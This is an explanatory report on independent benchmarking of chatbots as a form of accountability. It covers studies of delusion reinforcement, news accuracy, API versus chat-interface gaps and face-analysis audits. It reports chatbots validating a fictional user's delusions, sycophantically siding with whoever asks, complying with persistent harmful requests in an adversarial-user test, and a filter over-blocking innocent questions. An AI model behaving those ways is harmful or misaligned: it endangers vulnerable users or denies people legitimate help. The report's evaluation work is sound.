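# Independent academic benchmarking of deployed chatbots as a form of accountability

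## What is independent benchmarking of chatbots, and how could it hold a company to account?

Independent benchmarking of chatbots means putting the same questions to several companies' chatbots, scoring the answers by the same rule, and publishing the scores beside the companies' names. University researchers do this regularly and do not need the companies' consent. A bad score may embarrass a company, but whether it also makes the company change its product depends on who reads the score and what power they have.

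*“AI Psychosis” in Context*, a study from the City University of New York and King's College London, is a good example. In December 2025, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five AI models the transcript of a long conversation in which a fictional user called Lee comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. Each model then answered further messages from Lee, who proposed, for example, to stop taking psychiatric medication or to cut off family. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, scored every answer from 0 to 3 on risky behavior (such as confirming the delusion) and on protective behavior (such as urging Lee to seek help). The average risk score was 1.91 for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 1.60 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 1.51 for OpenAI's older GPT-4o, 0.26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant. The gap between the three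 higher-scoring models and the two lower-scoring ones was statistically significant, but the differences within each group were not. The paper went online on April 15, 2026, and the technology news site 404 Media reported which models had done badly.

### The basic terms

A deployed chatbot is a conversational AI product available to the public. It includes the underlying language model and anything the company has added to it, such as hidden instructions, filters, and web search. Ordinary users reach it through a website or app, while software reaches the model through an API, a paid programming connection that accepts prompts and returns raw answers. Nicholls and colleagues used an API and added no hidden instructions of their own, so strictly speaking they compared models rather than deployed chatbots. They acknowledge that someone typing Lee's messages into the Grok or Gemini app might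 have gotten different responses.

Product names are also unreliable, because a company can keep the name and change the model behind it. The researchers chose the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, a fixed, dated version, as a high-risk baseline because case reports had linked that model to real users' delusions. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, so one of the five scores is for a model that is no longer a product. Companies also make silent updates, which change a deployed system's behavior without any public notice tied to a named version and date.

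A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule for comparing systems. The one in the delusion study consists of sixteen prompts and ten scoring categories, and the researchers posted all of it online, along with the transcript and every answer, so others can reuse it. In November 2026, *SimAI* (2026), a paper by another team, applied the same scoring to three of the models but replaced the researcher's role-play with 42 simulated users. Claude Opus 4.5 again scored as the safest. The order of the other two reversed, with GPT-4o scoring as riskier than Gemini 3 Pro, though the first study had found no significant difference between them. Claude's repeated result is mild evidence that its lead reflects the model and not just the peculiarities of one conversation with Lee.

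In an independent test of a chatbot, the people who design, pay for and publish the test are neither employed nor controlled by the company being tested. They may still have interests of their own. *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, is a Stanford-led test of six chatbots on same-day news questions. Two of its eight authors list an affiliation with Together AI, itself an AI company. Readers may want to know that even if Together AI had no product in the test.

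### Who tests, and who pays

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-society organization, and a team examined perhaps hundreds of efforts to assess AI systems. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen sorts them by how narrow the question is and how independent the tester is from the company. Benchmarks are among the narrowest assessments. They produce numbers that can be compared across companies, but miss any harm for which nobody wrote a question. A tester with no contract can publish freely and need not fear retaliation from an employer or client, but usually cannot see the technical details and usage logs that would explain a result.

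| Tester | Who usually pays | Who decides what to publish | Main weakness as a check on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | Universities and research grants | The researchers | They see answers, not causes, and publish slowly |
| The company's own staff | The company | The company | It can keep bad results private |
| Auditors whom the company hires | The company | Often the contract | They depend on the client for income and access |
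| Fact-checkers | Donors and grant-makers | The fact-checker | They cover only the claims they have checked |
| Broadcasters and magazines | Audiences, sponsors, sometimes the state | The editors | They want a story, and the test may be small |
| Ratings companies | Business customers | The ratings company | AI companies may be among the customers |
| Campaign groups | Members, donors and foundations | The group | It may choose questions that suit its demands |

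The boundary between academic benchmarking and related work is not clear-cut. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a 2025 comparison of eight AI search engines, came from the Tow Center, which belongs to a university's journalism school but publishes in a magazine. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) calls the Stanford news test an "audit", but the word also covers inspections that a company invites. Auditors with inside access do a quite different job, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for their work.

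Testers outside universities supply some evidence that academic papers lack, mainly because they work fast and ask companies for comment. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that appeals to readers for donations, began a series of reports on its own chatbot benchmark with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested eleven named chatbots on ten false claims in May 2026 for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That July, it joined the American public broadcaster NPR in a test of false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard put 30 questions by hand to six chatbots, and NPR collected the AI summaries that appear above search results. The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. The summaries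 did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed more often than they succeeded.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which people often say that criticism "holds a company to account". Transparency alone does not qualify, because information can be public without anyone in particular examining it.

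Bovens was writing about ministers, agencies and European officials, who exercise public authority, and the forums were bodies such as parliaments, courts and audit offices. A private company is in a different position, so the definition must be applied to it with some care. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, applies it to tests of bias in AI systems and treats the regulator as the forum. Often no regulator is ready to act on a university study of a chatbot, so the forum is a loose mix of the researchers, their readers and the press.

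Such a study does supply information. Normally the actor reports to the forum, but here the researchers collect the facts themselves, so the company cannot select them. The facts cover only behavior; the transcripts show that Gemini went along with Lee's beliefs, but not what Google knew about this before release or why it released the model anyway. The study also supplies a full judgment by ranking the models, naming the failures, and arguing that the safer models set a standard other developers should now meet. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later academic treatment, puts the actor's explanation before the debate, whereas a benchmark begins with the verdict, and any explanation from the company comes afterward.

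A company whose chatbot is benchmarked has no duty to give an account of the results. NPR's test covered the products of eight companies. Six responded in some way, but SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, and the Russian search company Yandex did not reply. Google disagreed with the method and called the questions rare. Anthropic said that it welcomes independent feedback. These responses were voluntary, and each company chose what to address. For Bovens, an actor who is free to offer any account it likes, or none, is not yet rendering account.

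Researchers also cannot punish anyone. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, since without it an actor is only passing on information. But the consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity that ruins a career, and they can come from someone other than the forum. An ombudsman, for example, investigates and recommends, usually without power to enforce, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability. University researchers do similar work, but unlike an ombudsman they have no legal mandate and no parliament expecting their report. A benchmark can therefore hold a company to account only when somebody with formal or informal power over the company acts on the result.

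### Five routes from a score to a changed product

OpenAI appears in both groups of the delusion study, with a risky model from 2024 and a much safer one from December 2025. The study cannot have caused that improvement, because it came afterwards. Companies constantly revise their chatbots for many reasons, including lawsuits and press reports, so anyone who credits a benchmark with a change needs to explain how the score led the company to make it. A re-test, which repeats an earlier test on the same companies' products, can show that behavior changed but cannot by itself show why.

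Benchmarking leads to change most directly when a company's engineers read about a flaw and fix it. To do so, they need the failing prompts as well as the score, the flaw must still exist in the current version, and their managers must agree that it is a flaw. The engineers must then fix the underlying fault, not just the published examples. After NPR gave Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, those questions stopped producing summaries. Google told NPR that some of its responses had changed too. Both companies' systems therefore responded differently within weeks, but the missing summaries don't show how Bing would handle the next false story. Publishing accurate information does not reliably correct chatbots either. Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after its fact-checkers had written about them.

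A second possibility is that customers leave, which is what consumer-testing organizations count on. Customers must hear of the result, care about it more than about price or habit, and find a rival that scores better and still does the job. The company must also notice the loss and connect it with the score. Direct evidence for chatbots is lacking, but Bovens mentions a suggestive case from schools. Dutch and British inspectors put reports on individual schools online, with figures that made comparison easy. There was little evidence that many parents moved their children or complained because of the reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Perhaps the mere thought of parents reading the reports was enough. But the reports had the backing of a state inspectorate, which a psychology department's preprint lacks. Consumer choice is also especially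 poorly suited to delusions, because someone who has come to depend on a chatbot as the only partner who understands them is unlikely to shop around for a more skeptical one. Hospitals, schools and employers that buy chatbots in bulk are more likely to read a comparison.

Regulators, prosecutors or courts could act on the finding and impose sanctions, which researchers cannot do. That requires a law that covers the behavior, an official willing to use it, and evidence about the right product at the right date. A defense lawyer could easily challenge API results from a retired snapshot. A law can also require testing itself, as in New York City, where employers must commission an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. No comparable rule gives the delusion study a legal role. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, did list the finding in its public monitor of AI incidents,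 in an entry dated eight days after the preprint, *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026). The entry carries no penalty, and a notice on it states that the monitor does not express the OECD's official views. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), in which Apollo Research explains how it expects its own auditing to matter, concedes that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them.

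A bad score can damage a company's reputation with people whose goodwill it needs, including investors, business partners, recruits and its own staff. For that to happen, they must learn of the score, believe it, and blame the company rather than "AI" in general. Naming the best performers as well as the worst makes it harder for a company to claim that the problem is unsolved across the industry, because a competitor's model, given the same 116 turns of conversation, told Lee to get help. Staff can then ask why their own product does not do the same. Much of this pressure would be invisible from outside, so its effect is hard to verify. The pressure may also begin before a test. Apollo Research argues that a company has reason to take more care if it expects an audit and expects that failing would lose it money or damage its reputation. An academic test has this effect only if companies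 expect another one.

Finally, a company may adopt the outside test as its own target and run it on each new model before release. The test's influence could then last longer than that of any news story. For this to happen, the test materials must be public, the company must be able to apply the scoring method without the original researchers, and the test must be inexpensive enough to run often. The delusion benchmark easily meets the first condition. The other two are harder to meet because trained people had to read and score 195 answers for five models, though simulated users like those in *SimAI* would make new test conversations cheaper to produce. The score must also reflect something that matters to users, because a team with a numerical target will work to improve the number. Apollo Research lists overfitting, in which a system gets better at the audit without becoming safer in general,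 among the limits of auditing.

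## How is a comparative study done, and does it measure what users get?

Researchers who compare chatbots have to decide which questions to ask, which products to test, how to access them, how often to ask, who grades the answers, and which numbers to publish. Any of these decisions can change the ranking, and each gives a low-scoring company something to object to. The hardest objection to answer is that the study did not test the company's product, because researchers usually send their questions through an API while the public uses a chat website or app.

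A comparative study takes a lot of judgment. One example is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study that tested chatbots on news for 14 days in February 2026 and released its code, data and results.

### Choosing the questions

The researchers wanted questions whose answers no model could have learned in training, so they based them on each day's news. Every day they collected the top fifteen stories from each of six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 multiple-choice questions per service, in that service's language, about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation. One Hindi question asked when and where a Lamborghini had crashed in Kanpur. Over two weeks this produced 2,100 questions, each with one right answer and four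 plausible wrong ones. The right answer rotated through the five positions in a fixed order, so a model that tended to pick "A" had no advantage.

Two of these choices may have favored particular companies. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and came first, with 95.6% correct against 95.0% for xAI's Grok 4. A model may do better on questions it phrased itself, and the researchers warn against reading much into gaps of about a point at the top. The BBC tells AI companies' software to stay off its pages and has threatened legal action over unauthorized copying, so a company that complies will have more trouble finding the BBC story behind a question. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Claude still got 90.4% right, because the researchers accepted the right fact from any source and other outlets often reported it. But Anthropic could reasonably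 object that the test may penalize a company for respecting a publisher's wishes.

The questions were also easier than real ones. Each gave the date, described the event correctly, and had an answer in a prominent, easily searchable outlet. A question from someone who only half remembers a headline from a local paper is harder to answer.

### Choosing the products and how to reach them

The study covered six models from four companies, each with its company's own web search switched on. A company may offer several models at once, and free and paying users may not get the same one. The GPT-5 model in the test dated from August 2025, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 two months before the test began. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, about ten points behind the leaders, and OpenAI could say that it was no longer the company's best model. But testing only the best model would reveal little about what people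 using older or cheaper ones get.

Some testers choose an account as well as a model. States United's *AI and Elections*, a test of how well AI platforms answer voters' questions, used a free ChatGPT account and tested Google's AI both in a private browsing session and through an account with a history of election-skeptic browsing. This design can detect whether a company gives different answers to different kinds of users, which an anonymous API request cannot do.

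Suzgun and colleagues sent every question through an API, from servers in the United States. They set out to measure the production systems that hundreds of millions of people use, and Stanford HAI describes the six chatbots as "user-facing". They tested each model with its search tool, which is closer to the product than a bare model, but not necessarily with the hidden instructions and filters of the chat interface. Search engines also tailor results to the user's country, so a Hindi speaker in Delhi might get more Hindi sources than a server in the US did.

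Researchers use an API mostly for practical reasons. The main test required 12,600 answers. Pasting one question a minute into a website would take a person 210 hours, and that person could not put the same question to all six systems at the same moment. Software can operate a website instead, but it breaks easily, and a company's terms of service may forbid it.

### Repeated runs and sampling error

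A chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time. Suzgun and colleagues asked each model each question only once, but they could compare its scores across 14 days. For the top three models, the daily score typically differed from the average by only one or two points. Other tasks produce much less stable results. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a McGill University study, tested whether persistent users could get chatbots to produce harmful content, and ran each test up to three times. In 27% of the tests, the chatbot produced harmful content on one attempt but not on another. Some of that variation came from the simulated user, who worded the requests differently each time. Even so, passing a test once was weak evidence that a chatbot was safe.

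Repeating a question shows how consistent a chatbot is, but it does not make up for having too few questions, because another selection might have been easier or harder. Suppose a tester draws 200 prompts at random from a large pool and a chatbot fails on half of them. The standard error of a failure rate p on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 7 points, so the failure rate on the whole pool could easily be anywhere from 43% to 57%. To halve the margin, the tester would need four times as many prompts.

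Comparing two chatbots on separate samples is harder than scoring one, because both scores are uncertain. With 200 prompts each, the standard error of the difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²), about 5 points, so the margin of error is about 10. If one chatbot fails on 50% of its prompts and the other on 44%, the tester cannot tell which is better.

Using the same prompts for both chatbots makes the comparison much more precise, because a hard prompt tends to be hard for every chatbot and its difficulty cancels out. Suppose chatbots A and B get the same result on 180 of 200 shared prompts. Of the other 20, A alone fails 16 and B alone fails 4, so A's failure rate is 6 points higher. The standard error is now √((d − D²)/n), where d is the share of prompts on which the chatbots disagree, D is the difference between their failure rates, and n is the number of prompts. Here that is √((0.10 − 0.06²)/200),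 or about 2.2 points, which gives a margin of error of 4.3 points. A 6-point difference that would mean little on separate samples is now fairly good evidence that B is better. The benefit disappears if the chatbots' failures are unrelated. Two chatbots that each failed on a random half of the prompts would disagree on about half of them, and the margin would return to 10 points.

Suzgun and colleagues gave all six models the same questions at the same time, and used more than ten times as many questions as in this example. For a model that gets 95% right, 2,100 independent questions would give a margin of error of about one point. But that margin covers only chance variation in which questions were drawn. It doesn't account for a pool of questions that differs from what users ask, errors in the answer key, or testing the wrong product.

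### Grading the answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade because software only has to read the letter, but the resulting score can be misleading. The researchers sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 137 of them, the model had found the right information but had given its answer in a form the software could not score. Someone reading those answers might have been satisfied.

More often, the multiple-choice format overstates the models' accuracy, because the right answer is among the options. To measure this effect, Suzgun and colleagues also asked one day's questions from April 2026 without the options. Three AI models from different companies graded the free answers against the answer key. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to between 70.2% and 71.1%, depending on the grader, though the ranking of the six models did not change. All three graders agreed on 94.7% of the answers, which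 suggests the grading was consistent, but they could all have made the same mistakes, and the researchers had not yet checked a sample against human judgment.

Human graders can also be unreliable when the task is less clear-cut. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton-led study, two research assistants scored ChatGPT's responses to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for eight behaviors, such as flattery, pushback and referrals to outside help. The correlation between the two assistants' scores was only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each assistant agreed more closely with an AI grader, GPT-5, than with the other assistant. The main findings held whichever grader the researchers used. When graders agree this weakly, a study's broad contrasts are more trustworthy than its scores for individual replies.

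Steel and colleagues chose a judge model from a company whose products they were not testing, to avoid having a company's model judge its own chatbot.

### Reporting the results

Average accuracy over all six models and all 2,100 questions was 88.1%, and the top systems scored around 95%. The most useful finding, which neither figure shows, is that the models were much less accurate in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi, where every model did worst, and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five BBC services. Part of the gap came from subject matter, since BBC Hindi carries more of the local, transport and education stories on which models did poorly in every language. But Hindi also lagged when the researchers compared stories on the same subject.

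The researchers traced most errors to the search step. In one case, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a model found an English-language industry site that put the figure at 10–12%, and answered 10%. A finding like this is more useful to an engineer than a rank because it shows which part of the system needs work.

The ranking also depended on which weakness the researchers looked for. They put a false detail in some questions, such as a figure attributed to the wrong organization, and gave 100 of these questions to each of four models. The four had scored between 88% and 96% on the ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. Because a company or a critic could truthfully publish only the result that suits them, a fair report needs both. It also needs the exact model names, dates, settings and means of access,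 so that readers know what was tested.

### Do API scores carry over to the chat interface?

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), also at Stanford, tested this directly in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts to the APIs and websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They tested seven systems, counting each model or mode a user can select as one system, on nine benchmarks. Six cover general abilities: science, school math, academic subjects, resistance to common misconceptions, and two kinds of common sense. The other three cover social bias, expert knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. Because websites are slow to query, the researchers cut the six general benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858 and took samples from the other three. They ran each question five times on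 both the API and the website.

The researchers spent most of their effort making the two sides comparable. They used new accounts with chat history and memory turned off, and kept the subscription plan and network the same throughout. Each run used a fresh browser profile and a new chat for each question. They turned off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's website had no such switch, so they asked Gemini on both sides not to search. Their software waited until every session was ready, then submitted the question to all of them within seconds, so that an update in between could not explain a difference. They converted the web pages to plain text and graded both sets of answers the same way. One researcher checked 1,280 of the gradings by hand and found that 98.7% were correct.

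All seven systems were less accurate in the chat interface than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6). The averages below give equal weight to each of the nine benchmark scores that Wang and colleagues report.

| System | API average (%) | Chat interface average (%) | Largest API lead on one benchmark (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 91.4 | 89.4 | 7.8 (sycophancy) |
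| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 91.0 | 86.6 | 19.0 (sycophancy) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5 | 87.9 | 11.0 (sycophancy) |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 89.7 | 84.7 | 19.0 (common sense) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 10.8 (sycophancy) |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 86.0 | 83.9 | 8.7 (misconceptions) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.8 | 77.3 | 28.4 (sycophancy) |

Wang and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 5.0 points lower on the website than through the API. For comparison, the benchmark scores of two successive OpenAI models, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant, differed by an average of 4.5 points when both were tested through the API.

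The sycophancy benchmark accounts for much of the overall gap. It uses pairs of posts adapted from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. One post in each pair is from the perspective of the person in the right, and the other is from the perspective of the other person. A model fails if it sides with the writer both times. The average gap was almost 12 points on this benchmark and about 2.4 points on the other eight. An API test of school math may therefore be a reasonable guide to how the chat interface performs, but an API test of sycophancy may make the product look considerably better than it is. Many studies in this field are designed to measure behavior closer to sycophancy than to school math.

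The researchers compared the chat interface with the API on 63 combinations of system and benchmark and found a statistically significant difference in 42 of them, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The chat interface did worse in 40 of the 42 and better in two, both involving GPT 5.3 Instant, on social bias and on one of the common-sense benchmarks. The chat interface was also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the chat interface and 96.9% of the time through the API.

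The 3.4-point loss was uneven across systems, so it also changed their rankings. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each benchmark by API score and again by chat interface score, then calculated how well the two rankings matched, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.52, ranging from 0.07 for school math to 0.96 for both expert knowledge and misconceptions. On the bias benchmark, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat interface (90.8% to 93.9%).

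Much of this reshuffling happened where systems had similar scores, and larger differences mostly remained in the chat interface. On the academic-subjects benchmark, all seven systems were within about four points of one another, so tiny changes could reorder them, and the match was only 0.11. On expert knowledge, API scores ranged from 14% to 63%, and the order barely changed. The ranking by overall average in the table is also quite stable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Fast trade second and third place, GPT 5.4 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6 draw level, and the other three systems stay where they were.

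Wang and colleagues tried to make the API behave like the website by adding versions of the website's hidden instructions to the API requests for five of the systems. Of the four companies in the news test, only xAI and Anthropic publish these instructions, so the study used versions that circulate publicly, which may be incomplete or out of date. The instructions made the API about as inconsistent as the chat interface, but accuracy still differed significantly between the two in 22 of 45 comparisons. Sometimes the instructions widened the gap. On one common-sense benchmark, they cut GPT 5.3 Instant's API score from 88.3% to 63.0%, while the chat interface scored 91.3%.

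The researchers also varied two settings, how randomly a model picks its words and how long it reasons, for four models on two benchmarks. Randomness had no significant effect on accuracy in any of the eight model-benchmark combinations, and reasoning time had a significant effect in only one. Most of the gap must come from something else in the companies' systems that outsiders cannot see.

The model behind a chatbot website may also differ from the one tested through the API. Wang and colleagues matched each website to the closest API model they could identify from public information, but they could not confirm the match because companies rarely disclose the exact version behind a product name. They tested three accounts per company and found no reliable sign that some accounts got a better model than others. The study covered only one subscription plan per company, and for ChatGPT that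 was the Enterprise plan, which most of the public does not have. It also used short exam-style questions instead of natural conversations. Because the plans differed, Wang and colleagues chose not to compare the companies with one another. Their result is strong evidence that API and website scores can differ, but much weaker evidence of how much they differ for someone on a free account.

### When the chat interface does better

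A chatbot can also comply with harmful requests less often in its app than through its API. Steel and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude both ways in May and June 2026. One AI model played a determined user who kept pressing for harmful content of the kinds covered by a Canadian online-safety bill, and another judged whether the chatbot had fully complied. Each chatbot had 60 of these conversations through the API and 60 in the app. ChatGPT fully complied in 62% of them through the API but only 38% in the app. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large, although each set of 60 conversations included repeats of the same 20 tests and so provides less information than 60 different tests would.

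The researchers could not tell whether the app behaved more safely than the API because of its extra safeguards, a different model, or both. They had tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the app mostly used the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the more powerful GPT-5.5. The cause hardly matters to a user, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether OpenAI's safeguards work, or to a developer building another app on the same API.

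The other chatbots tested both ways showed little difference. Gemini complied in 62% of conversations through the API and 67% in the app, a gap of three conversations out of 60. Claude complied once through the API and four times in the app. Meta AI had no public API at the time, so the researchers could test only the app, which complied in 5% of conversations. A filter in Meta's product blocked 87% of the conversations, often at a harmless opening message. Testing only the underlying model would not have shown that the filter prevents harmful answers but can also block people with innocent questions.

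Kirgis and colleagues found that whether a model behaves worse through the API or the chat interface can differ even between two models from the same company. Their research assistants pasted messages into ChatGPT by hand, and the team ran the same 14 scenarios through the API. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behavior through the API, and it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the chat interface behaved somewhat worse. OpenAI's documentation presents the two API models in this study as the way to test what ChatGPT users get, so the mismatch doesn't arise simply because researchers chose the wrong model. However, 14 conversations per version is a small sample. The finding also bears on GPT-4o's high API score for risk in the delusion study by Nicholls and colleagues, but researchers can't simply use the Princeton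 figures to adjust that score, because it comes from a different snapshot of the model.

Tone can vary as well. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that seven models' answers to psychological questionnaires showed less hostility through the API than through the chat interface. The size and direction of the gap depend on the company, the model, and the behavior being measured, so no single correction can turn an API score into a chat interface score.

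### "Meaningless": the election study of 2024

Well before anyone had measured the difference this carefully, companies had objected that such tests don't measure what users get. In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the journalism organization Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, brought together more than 40 election officials and other experts. They put 26 questions that a voter might ask to OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, and judged the 130 answers in small teams. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reported that the answers were often inaccurate and sometimes harmful. A majority of the team rated the answer inaccurate in 51% of cases, and at least one expert objected in 63%. None of the models' answers correctly stated that Texas bars voters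 from wearing a MAGA hat to the polls.

Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* explains that using APIs let the experts send one question to all five models at once and see the answers side by side. Three of the models' answers came through outside hosting services rather than directly from the developers.

In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called the analysis "meaningless" because, he said, Llama 2 was a model for developers and the public would use Meta AI instead. Fortune (2024) carried a shorter version of his reply. Roberts said Meta had put the same questions to Meta AI, and most of the answers had directed users to state election authorities. Google said its API might perform differently from its chatbot. In mid-February, after the test, Anthropic had announced a pop-up that would send people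 with election questions to a nonpartisan voting site, and it confirmed that the pop-up would not appear through the API. OpenAI spoke in general terms about building on its safety work, and Mistral did not reply.

The authors had acknowledged this limitation, writing that the chatbots might do better or worse than the APIs. They argued that the APIs are products too, since other companies build apps on them and a voter could be getting answers from Llama 2 without knowing it. The chatbot services Perplexity Labs and Poe both used the model at the time. Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?* describes another test that avoided the problem by presenting debunked election claims to five consumer products. There too, ChatGPT failed to debunk known misinformation.

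The evidence from 2026 supports the companies' narrow point that an API score is not a score for the chat interface, even when researchers use the right model and copy every setting they can. The objection is especially strong when the public product includes something the API lacks, such as Anthropic's pop-up or the filter that Steel and colleagues found in Meta AI. It was stronger still for Meta in 2024, because the study tested a model Meta offered to developers, not Meta's own chatbot.

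Still, calling API results "meaningless" goes too far. In the McGill study, Gemini complied far more often than Claude through both the API and the chat interface. In the study by Wang and colleagues, systems that were far apart through the API generally stayed far apart in the chat interface. All seven systems in that study did worse in the chat interface, so a company can't assume that its public product would have done better. Meta's own check of Meta AI was the right kind of evidence, but readers couldn't judge the answers from a spokesman's summary. A company that believes an API test has misrepresented its chatbot can run the published questions through the chat interface and release the full transcripts.

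In the Stanford news test, likewise, Gemini 3 Flash's lead of 0.6 points over Grok 4 doesn't show which app is more accurate. The Hindi gap is more likely to be real for users, because it was nearly ten points wide and appeared in all six models. Its size is uncertain because the US servers may have widened it. Testing the apps from within India would give a better estimate.

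## What did companies do after the Gender Shades audit named them?

The best-measured early case of researchers publicly naming companies involves face-analysis software, not chatbots. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well three companies' programs could classify people in photographs as men or women, and published the error rates beside the companies' names. Fifteen months after the first test, a follow-up study tested the companies' newer programs on the same photographs. All three had improved a great deal, but it is harder to show that naming the companies caused the improvement.

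### The audit

The three programs came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. Each company sold gender classification through an API, which other businesses built into their own products. Buolamwini and Gebru chose Microsoft and IBM for their large investments in AI and their market share. They added Face++ because earlier research had found that face-recognition systems from Asia and the West each tended to do better on faces from their own region.

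Existing test sets could hide a failure on dark-skinned people. In the two the researchers examined, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. They therefore built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in six countries where many members are women: Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker". About 270 of the portraits showed darker-skinned women.

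Overall, the programs were right 88% to 94% of the time, which might have satisfied a buyer. The error rates by sex and skin type, measured in April and May 2017, were much less reassuring:

| Company | Darker-skinned women (%) | Darker-skinned men (%) | Lighter-skinned women (%) | Lighter-skinned men (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
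| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Guessing gender by tossing a coin would give an error rate of 50%. Poorer image quality in the African portraits could have explained the differences in error rates, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which had good resolution and consistent lighting. They found the same pattern, and every mistake Microsoft's program made on those portraits was on a darker-skinned woman.

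The audit was not fully independent of Microsoft. Gebru did the work as a graduate student at Stanford but had joined Microsoft's research lab by the time it was published. Microsoft also had the lowest error rates, though it was still criticized.

On December 19, 2017, before the results were public, the researchers sent all three companies a version of the paper with the company names removed. Computer security researchers do something similar when they privately warn a software maker about a flaw and allow time for a repair. The New York Times reported the findings, with names, on February 9, 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference two weeks later.

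### The re-test

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on August 21, 2018. They added Amazon, whose software police were using, and Kairos, a small face-recognition company that had publicly discussed the first audit.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 → 2018 (%) | Overall error, 2017 → 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 → 1.5 | 6.2 → 0.5 |
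| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5 → 4.1 | 9.9 → 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 → 17.0 | 12.1 → 4.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured → 22.5 | Not measured → 6.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured → 31.4 | Not measured → 8.7 |

The paper's main result is that error rates for darker-skinned women fell by "17.7% - 30.4%" at the named companies, measured in percentage points. In relative terms, IBM cut its error rate by about half, Megvii by almost nine-tenths and Microsoft by more than nine-tenths. Overall error fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points. The test set has about 270 darker-skinned women, so each company's error rate for this group has a margin of error of up to six points. Chance cannot explain improvements this large, but IBM's 5.5-point lead over Kairos is much less certain.

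Raji and Buolamwini report that all three named companies released new versions within seven months of being privately notified in December. IBM took 66 days, Microsoft 189 and Megvii 190. IBM's new version came out two weeks after the public naming.

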